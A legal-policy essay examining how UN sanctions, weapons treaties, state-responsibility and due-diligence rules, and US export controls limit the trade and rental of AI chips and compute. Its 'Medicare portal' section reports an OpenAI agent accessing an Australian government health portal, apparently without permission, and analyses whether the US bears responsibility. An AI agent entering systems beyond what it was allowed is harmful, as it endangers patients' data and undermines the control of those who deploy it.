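# How Existing International Norms Limit the Trade and Use of AI Chips and Compute

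## AI chips, international norms and the missing institution

An AI chip is a processor built or used for the large-scale calculations that AI systems require. Most are graphics processing units, such as Nvidia's H100, or purpose-built designs, such as Google's tensor processing units. Compute is the processing power these chips supply, whether the user owns them or rents time on them. A developer needs compute to train a model and to run it each time it answers a user.

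Governments now treat chips and compute as matters of national security. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and has since extended its controls to many other countries. No international body has a mandate to set, monitor or enforce rules on chips or compute. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), law student Shivam Kumar asks, "what existing norms already limit how the current vacuum is managed?" A norm here is a rule or standard of conduct, binding or not. Several kinds apply to chips, although states wrote most of them without AI in mind.

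### From chip design to rented compute

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the chip industry as a network of specialists rather than a single production line. Large American companies, led by Nvidia, do most of the design work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), though cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and Alibaba and Huawei in China, now design their own chips. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

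Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one working part. Server makers mount these parts on boards and in racks. A data-centre operator installs the racks and either uses the compute itself or rents it out, as cloud companies do.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how few suppliers each step has. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging alone contributes 8,100 (90 × 90).

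| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% (all three) | 2,030 |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | not available |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Most advanced fabrication | Plants in Taiwan | 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
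| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three largest cloud companies | 63% (all three) | 1,410 |

The Taiwan figure appears to come from work published in 2021, so it may be out of date. The cloud figures measure revenue, which is only a rough proxy for installed chips. The general pattern does not depend on either.

In practice, a high score means that somebody can cut off the supply. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for one of these inputs would hardly matter, because each is a small part of the cost of the finished product, whereas losing the input would stop production. Most of these chokepoints also lie inside a single state's territory, where a government can close them by national law. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales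 to the United States in 2024. But no state controls every step. American designers and cloud firms depend on Asian fabrication and memory, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, while the foundries depend on foreign equipment.

Most finished AI chips go to a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

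A chip's location does not determine who owns or uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own country figures. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked at 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. These figures are a first estimate, because the study relied on public reports up to 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Even so, they suggest that a country can build a large data centre on its own territory and still share legal authority over it with the operator's home state.

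### What makes a norm binding, and on whom

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them because they consented to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rules that parties must perform a treaty in good faith and that a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without its consent. The United Nations Charter is also a treaty, and it requires every UN member to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. These duties fall on states and usually bind a chip seller only when a state turns them into national law.

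Customary international law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it. It binds all states, even without a signed treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A custom specific to compute would be hard to prove, because states have been restricting AI chips for only a few years and disagree about whether they should. The customary rules that do apply are older and more general. They include a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory, and limits on its authority over conduct abroad, for which the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 is still the usual starting point.

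Export controls are national rules that forbid sending an item abroad, or passing it on there, without a government licence. Exporters who break them can face fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In January 2026, for example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

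Soft law consists of written international commitments that are not legally binding. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states agrees on lists of arms and dual-use items to control. An entry on these lists binds exporters only after a member state writes it into its own law. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is also soft law. A government that ignores such a commitment may face political consequences, but no court can order it to comply on the basis of the commitment alone.

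Finally, some national laws apply across borders. Richardson and colleagues describe two grounds on which a state may claim this authority. The territorial principle covers conduct inside the state's territory or with substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the home country of a data-centre operator matters. US export controls also apply to items themselves, wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over some foreign-made goods because they were made with US technology or software.

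It is disputed whom such a law binds. Kumar argues that foreign chip companies comply with the American rules because BIS could otherwise put them on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American suppliers. This explains why they comply, but not whom the rules legally bind. A rule can bind a Taiwanese company under US law while Taiwan has no obligation to follow it, and neither fact settles whether international law allowed the United States to make the rule.

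### What the vacuum consists of

There is no treaty on compute. No treaty caps how much a state or company may hold, requires anyone to declare that amount, or entitles a state to buy chips.

AI has no international inspectorate. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, observes that no multilateral body employs technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that no international arrangement exists for evaluating training runs. British and American government institutes test advanced models under voluntary agreements with the developers, but testing models gives a foreign government little information about who holds which chips.

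A state that cannot get chips because another state refuses to license them has no forum set up to hear its complaint. Kumar's account of this problem rests on the AI Diffusion Rule, an American scheme of January 2025 that sorted every country into one of three tiers and has since been rescinded. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, but the formal rescission came only in November 2026. The problem remains, because the rule that rescinded the tiers also imposes licence requirements on certain advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS is taking comments on the new rule for 60 days, which is much weaker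 than a right to have another body review the decision.

Kumar goes too far in writing that a state in this position has no international legal forum at all. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring a complaint there about restrictions on the export of goods, although the trade rules contain a security exception and no panel has yet applied those rules to AI chips. But there is no forum that has authority over compute as such and that the state withholding the chips could not avoid.

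Kumar and Accascina both compare this situation with nuclear energy, which has had an international institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), since 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards. They declare their nuclear material and keep accounts of it, and IAEA inspectors visit the facilities to verify those accounts. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. Kumar stresses that the arrangement is unequal, because the nuclear-armed states face no equivalent check on their arsenals.

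It also depends heavily on cooperation. The agency's wider inspection powers come from an Additional Protocol that states are free not to sign. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reported that a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include a Saudi signature on the protocol. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that, by September 2026, inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June.

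The nuclear regime has a treaty and an inspectorate, but it offers little help to a state that suppliers turn away. A government that fails to obtain a reactor cannot appeal to the IAEA, because supplier states decide on exports under their own laws. It can at least cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, whereas no treaty recognises a comparable right to compute.

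Several researchers think an inspectorate for chips would be feasible. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued early on that governments can govern compute because chips are detectable and countable, can be withheld, and come from very few suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 fabrication plants would need monitoring. It favours tracking chips from the factory over monitoring data centres alone, since a state might build some data centres in secret or spread one training run across many sites.

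The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring the chip supply chain from memory and fabrication through to server assembly. It also suggests a possible ban on renting chips in member states to customers from non-member states. The draft acknowledges that China's growing domestic supply chain complicates this plan. No state has adopted any part of the draft, so it is not law.

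### Law without an institution

Older international law still applies to AI chips even without an institution dedicated to them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was signed in October 1947, before the first transistor was demonstrated, but its limits on export restrictions apply to chips because chips are goods. A Security Council ban on supplying a sanctioned government can also cover AI chips without mentioning AI. Most international law has always worked this way, with states applying general rules to new objects and national agencies and courts enforcing them.

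Without an institution, the law works less well. Nobody collects or checks declarations. Each government initially interprets its own obligations, and a state that thinks it has been wronged has to seek its own remedy through protest, lawful retaliation or any tribunal that has jurisdiction. Where no rule applies, states are broadly free to act as they like, which most benefits the governments that control chokepoints in the supply chain.

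Existing norms limit this freedom in two ways. Some restrict who may obtain or use chips. These include UN sanctions, export controls and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, which means using chips in somebody else's data centre over a network. Other norms restrict the governments that impose such controls. These include trade treaties, customary limits on states' authority over conduct abroad, and the sovereign equality of states under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter.

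In practice, norms that restrict access to chips have more force than norms that protect it, whatever their formal rank. Restrictions on access fall mostly on companies, and the state that made them has officials, courts and penalties to enforce them. The norms that protect access restrict governments and apply between states. A company that cannot get chips has no standing to bring a WTO complaint, and its government may have reasons not to bring one.

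Kumar would add the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. The declaration is soft law, so a state without chips can cite it in an argument but can't base a legal claim on it. Sovereign equality is legally binding, but it is difficult to derive a duty to sell chips from it.

When a company rents compute, both sets of norms apply to the same deal. By the middle of the decade, US rules barred Chinese companies from buying top AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers.

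Suppose a company headquartered in China rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data centre run by a Singapore company. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC fabricated them in Taiwan. The Chinese company sends its work to the data centre and receives the results over a network. It never takes possession of a chip, and no chip leaves Malaysia.

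## UN sanctions, weapons treaties and the duty to prevent harm

No UN sanction prevents that rental, because the Security Council has no sanctions regime against China. If the customer were North Korean, Malaysia would have duties under the UN Charter regardless of American law. Sanctions are the most specific international law on who may receive chips. The weapons treaties are broader and vaguer, because they forbid help with certain weapons without listing the means. General international law also makes states responsible for some of the harm that others cause with their help or from their territory.

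### The ban on supplying North Korea

Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* is the nearest thing to a universal ban on chip transfers. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously after a North Korean ballistic missile launch. Paragraph 7 requires every UN member to prohibit the "direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer" to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Each state must apply the ban to its nationals as well as its territory, wherever the goods come from. Malaysia must therefore forbid a Malaysian trader from shipping servers to North Korea from a warehouse in Dubai.

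The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* (HS) classifies traded goods by codes whose first two digits give the chapter. It puts automatic data processing machines, which include servers, under heading 8471 in chapter 84. A bare processor is an integrated circuit and belongs to heading 8542 in chapter 85, where the American tariff schedule has a separate line for graphics processing units. Chips already built into computer units or parts fall under chapter 84. When the United States put a 25% tariff on advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it used codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

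Importers and customs officers argue about these codes. US Customs and Border Protection classified a Bitcoin-mining computer under heading 8543, while the importer wanted 8471. Such a dispute can change the tariff, but the North Korea ban applies either way because it covers all of chapters 84 and 85.

The word "industrial" in paragraph 7 leaves some doubt about the ban's scope. Paragraph 6 of the resolution, which bans North Korea's own exports, labels the same two codes simply "machinery" and "electrical equipment", so a defence lawyer could argue that the Council added "industrial" to paragraph 7 to exclude office computers. The better reading is that the codes define the ban, because customs officers classify goods by code and neither chapter has a separate division for industrial goods. This reading also fits a UN press summary of the resolution, which mentions "industrial equipment"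 and "machinery" separately but has no legal force. Even on the narrow reading, a rack of AI servers looks much more like industrial equipment than a laptop does.

The Council also bans particular items by name. Its North Korea sanctions committee, known as the 1718 Committee after the resolution that created it, approved a list of arms-related goods that appears in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 2 October 2017 from the Chair* (2017). One entry is "Neural network integrated circuits", with no minimum performance. Google's tensor processing units clearly fit that description. It is less clear whether an H100 does, because a graphics processing unit is a general parallel processor that also runs neural networks well. The list also includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which covers ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the technology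 to develop, produce or use them.

Whether the H100 is a listed item hardly matters for a sale of hardware, since paragraph 7 applies anyway, but it could determine whether a rental is banned. Paragraph 7 concerns the supply of goods, and a customer who logs in to a data centre receives none. However, Resolution 1718 of 2006 also bans technical services related to the use of listed items, and the committee's list of October 2017 extends that ban to the new entries. Renting out a listed chip to a customer in North Korea would arguably be such a service.

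The asset freeze also seems to cover rented compute. States must keep "economic resources" away from the people and companies on the UN sanctions list, and Resolution 2270 of 2016 defines these resources to include intangible assets that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. This argument applies to any type of chip, but it depends on who the customer is. Both arguments rely on interpreting texts that the Council wrote for other purposes, so a cloud company would prefer an explicit rule.

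In January 2017, China added a UN list from December 2016 to its export prohibitions, as a translation in NK News' *In full* (2017) shows. Resolution 2397 requires states to report on their measures and to seize banned items they find during inspections.

### Who monitors compliance

Until 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated violations and reported to the Council twice a year. Its mandate expired on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed a renewal, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The veto ended the panel's monitoring, but the legal duties remain because the sanctions have no expiry date.

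The 1718 Committee is still active, although it had no chair in August 2026 because Council members had not agreed on who would lead the Council's subsidiary bodies. It amended one entry on its sanctions list on 13 November, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to take over the panel's work. Its first two reports covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and North Korea's cyber activities. The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared in September 2026. None of the three is about AI chips, but the third shows how the team works. The members pool government information and open sources,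 and for this report they notified 35 countries in advance so that each could respond. The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media.

The MSMT has no mandate from the Council. Some Council members appear to think it lacks the authority of a UN body, as Security Council Report notes. North Korea has called its work illegal and irrelevant to the United Nations, according to ThePrint's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). The team's members seem to see this weakness too. In a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they asked the Council to re-establish the panel with its former strength and structure, though Russia could veto that as well.

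These objections concern who may investigate. A state that rejects the MSMT's findings must still stop servers from reaching North Korea, but it no longer has to expect questions from UN experts about particular shipments.

### The disputed sanctions on Iran

UN sanctions on Iran are narrower, and states disagree about whether they are in force. The Security Council suspended them under Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran. The resolution's "snapback" mechanism would restore the sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. In September, a draft resolution to continue the relief failed with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the record of the Council's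 *10,001st Meeting*.

The governments that invoked snapback hold that six resolutions returned at the end of the 30-day period. According to a US statement on Iran Watch, they target Iran's nuclear, ballistic missile, conventional arms and destabilising activities. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI noted in its review of 2017 that, for dual-use goods, the UN embargo on Iran followed the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. These lists concern nuclear and missile equipment, while the North Korea ban covers two whole customs chapters.

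An ordinary AI server therefore falls outside the Iran sanctions unless something links it to a banned programme. Under a catch-all clause in Resolution 1737 of 2006, a state must block an unlisted item if the state determines that the item would contribute to enrichment or to a nuclear delivery system. A state might therefore have to block a sale of H100s to an Iranian missile laboratory but not a sale to an Iranian hospital. Many governments apply much stricter sanctions under national law.

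China, Russia and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 has expired, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and like-minded Council members say that snapback was valid and revived the Iran sanctions committee and its expert panel. When the committee's work came before the Council in March 2026, Russia's delegate argued that there were no grounds for a briefing and said that Russia and China had already blocked the Council's programme of work for the month, according to a UN transcript.

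The procedural case for the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is strong, because Resolution 2231 required a Security Council vote to continue sanctions relief, and that vote failed. But no court has standing authority to settle the question, and exporters in China and Russia answer to governments that deny the sanctions are back in force.

### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 applies to every country, while the sanctions concern two. The Security Council adopted it in 2004 under its binding powers, and it covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. States may not support non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons, and they must make such attempts a crime. They must also keep "appropriate" and "effective" controls on the export, transit and re-export of related materials, including checks on end users and penalties for violations.

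A footnote to Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that appear in the relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements or on national control lists, and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI chips can meet the second condition because weapons designers run simulations on powerful processors. They may not meet the first, because the resolution calls on states to draw up control lists but prescribes no common one. A state that leaves AI chips off its own list can therefore argue that it has no duty to control them.

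A government that already controls chips can thus cite the resolution to argue that its controls serve a UN duty. The resolution is much less useful for compelling a neighbour to copy those controls. It also wouldn't justify controls that a state adopts purely to keep a commercial lead, since those have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

The duty is only lightly enforced. A Security Council committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, reviews states' reports on their laws and helps match requests for assistance with offers, but it can't punish a state whose controls are poor. However, because the duty comes from the Council under the Charter, a state can't avoid it by staying out of a treaty.

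### What the weapons treaties forbid

None of the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction mentions compute, but each has a clause on assistance that is broad enough to cover it. The clauses differ in whom they prohibit from helping whom.

| Treaty | Who must not assist | Whom they must not assist |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Any non-nuclear-weapon state that seeks nuclear weapons |
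| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | Every party | Any state, group of states or international organisation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | Every party | Anyone |

The nuclear treaty has the largest gap. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. If Washington licensed chips for a Chinese weapons laboratory, it would not breach the ban on assistance in Article I, because China is a nuclear-weapon state. The same licence for an Indian weapons laboratory would raise a serious question, because the treaty treats India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Another article requires all parties to attach safeguards to exports of nuclear material and of equipment specially designed to process it, but this does not cover general-purpose chips.

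The chemical and biological weapons conventions are broader. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must not help anyone, "in any way", to do what the convention prohibits. A government would breach this duty by knowingly giving a foreign military unit time on a supercomputer to design a nerve agent, just as it would by sending the ingredients. Because the duty covers every form of help, it is one of the few rules in international law that apply equally to owned and rented compute.

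Any powerful chip could in theory help to design a weapon, but no government reads the weapons treaties as a ban on selling computers. Purpose and context therefore have to distinguish unlawful assistance from ordinary trade. The purpose is often hard to know, because a data-centre operator usually can't see what its customer calculates, and its government knows even less.

The two conventions also require parties not to hamper peaceful economic and technological development, and to allow the exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. A state that cannot get chips for drug research could cite these articles against export restrictions. But the articles protect peaceful work in chemistry and biology, which is far short of a general right to buy processors.

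### The Arms Trade Treaty

Chips also guide conventional weapons, which the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates. Parties must refuse certain exports, for example when they know the buyer would use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians. The treaty covers eight categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons.

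AI chips are in none of these categories. The treaty also covers parts and components, but only when the exporter sends them in a form that lets the buyer assemble one of the listed weapons. It would cover a guidance computer in a kit of missile parts, but not a shipment of H100s, even if the buyer were an army that planned to use them for targeting.

In practice, the Arms Trade Treaty barely applies to compute. It encourages but does not require its parties to apply it to more goods than it lists, and it binds only those parties. China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and said in 2019 that it had no intention of doing so.

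### Knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act

A government that licenses chips may be responsible, under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, for what another government does with them. The UN's International Law Commission completed the articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that Article 16 reflects customary law.

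Suppose a government licenses the export of 1,000 H100s to a foreign army, and the army uses them to select civilians for attack. Five points have to be established:

- **A wrongful act.** The receiving state must itself violate international law. Attacks on civilians plainly do.
- **Aid by a state.** A private sale by Nvidia is not the conduct of the United States. An export licence is, because an official grants it.
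- **A real contribution.** The chips need not be essential, but the commission's commentary asks for a significant contribution.
- **Knowledge.** The licensing state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act. A general suspicion that armies misuse technology is too little.
- **A shared duty.** The act must also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. Every state must respect the ban on attacking civilians, so this is easy here. It would be hard if the receiving state had broken only a treaty that the supplier never joined.

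Lawyers disagree most about whether knowledge is enough. The article requires only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its aid to facilitate the wrong. Under the commentary's reading, a government that knew about the attacks but licensed the chips to please an ally or an exporter could escape responsibility. The text deserves more weight than the commentary, and a state that is practically certain how an army will use its chips is in a poor position to claim it hoped for something else.

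Where chips need no licence, a state may not be giving aid, because it has only failed to stop a private sale. Litigation is also difficult, because under its 1954 *Monetary Gold* judgment the ICJ won't decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. A claimant might have to bring the receiving state to court before the judges could consider the supplying state's conduct.

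### From minefields to data centres

Due diligence applies when a state has helped nobody but harm still comes from its territory. The leading case is the ICJ's 1949 decision in *Corfu Channel*. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The Court also relied on the duty of every state not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states.

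The Court would not presume that Albania knew about the minefield simply because it controlled the waters. But it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, since a state can rarely collect proof inside another's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and nobody could have laid the mines without its lookouts noticing.

Later judgments clarified the standard. In the Bosnian genocide case, the Court explained that a duty to prevent requires a state to try, using the means reasonably available to it, and that a state with more influence must do more. A claim must therefore show that the harm to another state's rights was sufficiently serious, that it was linked to the host state's territory, that the host state knew or should have known about it, and that the host state failed to take feasible steps to prevent it.

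The UN cyber norms adapt this idea to computer networks. A group of governmental experts proposed eleven voluntary norms in 2015. A later group, with experts from 25 states including the United States, China, Russia and Australia, explained them in a 2021 consensus report. One norm is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through information technology. A state that learns of such an act, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with it. The experts did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks, and they added that notice alone does not make a state responsible.

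These norms would allow Malaysia to host the Chinese customer in the data centre without monitoring its computations. If another government sent Malaysia credible evidence that the customer was using the chips to attack a hospital network, Malaysia should investigate and, if necessary, have the operator cut off the customer's access.

States disagree about whether international law requires due diligence in cyberspace or merely recommends it. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, regard it as an obligation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers restated the law on cyber operations, takes the same position. Supporters argue that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule about territory, which covers servers because they are physically located in a state. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have declined to recognise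 a binding rule specific to cyberspace. The British government has pointed out that states themselves describe the norm as non-binding, which suggests that they don't yet accept a legal duty.

The argument from *Corfu Channel* is stronger than these governments acknowledge. States don't normally have to prove a new customary rule for each new technology, and a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule on the same subject. But the sceptics are right that the duty's content is unclear. Even if some duty applies, there is too little state practice to show how quickly a state must act or how much harm triggers it.

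The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change strengthens the general duty to prevent harm. The Court unanimously found that customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, including by regulating private companies. It called the standard stringent and tied it to each state's capabilities, the available science and prior risk assessment.

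The opinion is directly relevant to data centres because of the electricity they use. A government that lets operators build gas-fired plants to power AI chips has to account for the plants' emissions in its climate policy. The opinion is only indirectly useful for cyber harm, because the Court was dealing with environmental damage, on which states have built up decades of treaties and practice. A cyber claimant would have to explain why the same demanding standard should apply to networks. Advisory opinions are also not binding in themselves, although states and courts give them great weight.

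### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. To invoke due diligence, Australia would first have to identify the state where the agent ran, because the duty depends on territory and control over infrastructure rather than on OpenAI's nationality. The United States, where OpenAI is based, is the obvious candidate. A state that only hosted the rented servers would face the same questions but would probably be less able to answer them.

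OpenAI's knowledge does not automatically count as the American government's knowledge. Australia would need evidence that officials knew of the agent's activity or had clear signs of it, and the access alone does not prove this. It is harder to infer knowledge here than it was in Albania's case, because an agent on a private company's servers is much less visible to a government than a minefield in a guarded channel.

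Australia could argue instead that Washington knew of the general risk that AI agents enter systems without permission, and should have regulated them beforehand. The climate opinion supports this kind of argument, since it says governments should assess risks and regulate companies before damage occurs. The cyber norms help less because they are mainly about stopping an act the state already knows about. They also refer to internationally wrongful acts, which a private company does not ordinarily commit. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids the second problem because its test is whether the operation would have violated Australia's rights if the host state had carried it out.

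Once it knew of the access, the United States could have warned Australia, asked OpenAI to stop the agent and preserve its records, and opened an investigation under its computer crime laws. Those steps would have prevented little if the access had already ended, and due diligence does not require a state to do the impossible.

The other obstacle is that the *Tallinn Manual* requires "serious adverse consequences". These need not be physical, and the theft of many patients' records or a long interruption of payments might qualify. Entry into a sensitive government system is a serious security failure for the agency concerned, but entry alone would probably fall short of that threshold, so a claim against the United States based only on access would fail. The claim would be much stronger if Australia had warned American officials while the agent was still active and they had ignored the warning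 as health records left the system.

The United States would also deny that any binding cyber-specific rule exists. It would be awkward for Australia to insist on one, because Australia has said that a state "should" take reasonable steps when it knows of wrongful activity and is able to stop it. A more practical option is available under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which both countries are parties. Australia can ask the United States to have the relevant computer data preserved for a criminal investigation, without first proving that the United States did anything wrong.

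## How the United States licenses AI chips as goods

A supplier shipping those 1,000 H100s to the Malaysian data centre today would need an American licence, even if there were no Chinese customer. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, control chips as goods, and BIS added Malaysia to the destinations that require a licence on 19 November 2026. A separate control covers renting the chips out once they are installed.

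An exporter first classifies the chip, then checks where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the EAR also set the policy BIS applies when reviewing the application, such as a presumption of denial.

### Classifying the H100

The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some servers belong to other entries because of their encryption functions. If they contain a 3A090 chip, their classification numbers end in ".z", and BIS controls them in much the same way.

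Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula counts each one as two operations. Manufacturers usually count the same way, so an exporter can multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations a second, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ across bit lengths, its TPP is the highest one.

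Nvidia also advertises a rate roughly twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The EAR use the lower, dense rate.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with advanced, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. The thresholds date from October 2023:

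| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes paragraph (a) as covering the most powerful data-centre chips, and paragraph (b) as covering weaker ones that can still train large AI systems. Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres, which excludes most gaming hardware.

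Performance density is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a designer cut the H100 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover it because its density would still be 19.4. If the designer cut the H100 into ten, each chip's TPP would be just under 1,600, and no part of the entry would cover it. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows the calculation.

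### Destination, end user and end use

BIS requires a licence to send 3A090 chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belong to the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. The D groups broadly reflect concerns about national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. With the five destinations that BIS added in November 2026, shipments to about 45 countries now need a licence whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company needs BIS's permission to resell its H100s to another company in Malaysia.

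An export can require a licence because of the buyer's nationality, even if the destination alone would not require one. Exporting AI chips to Germany requires no licence, for example, unless the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces this requirement to November 2023. It applies to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

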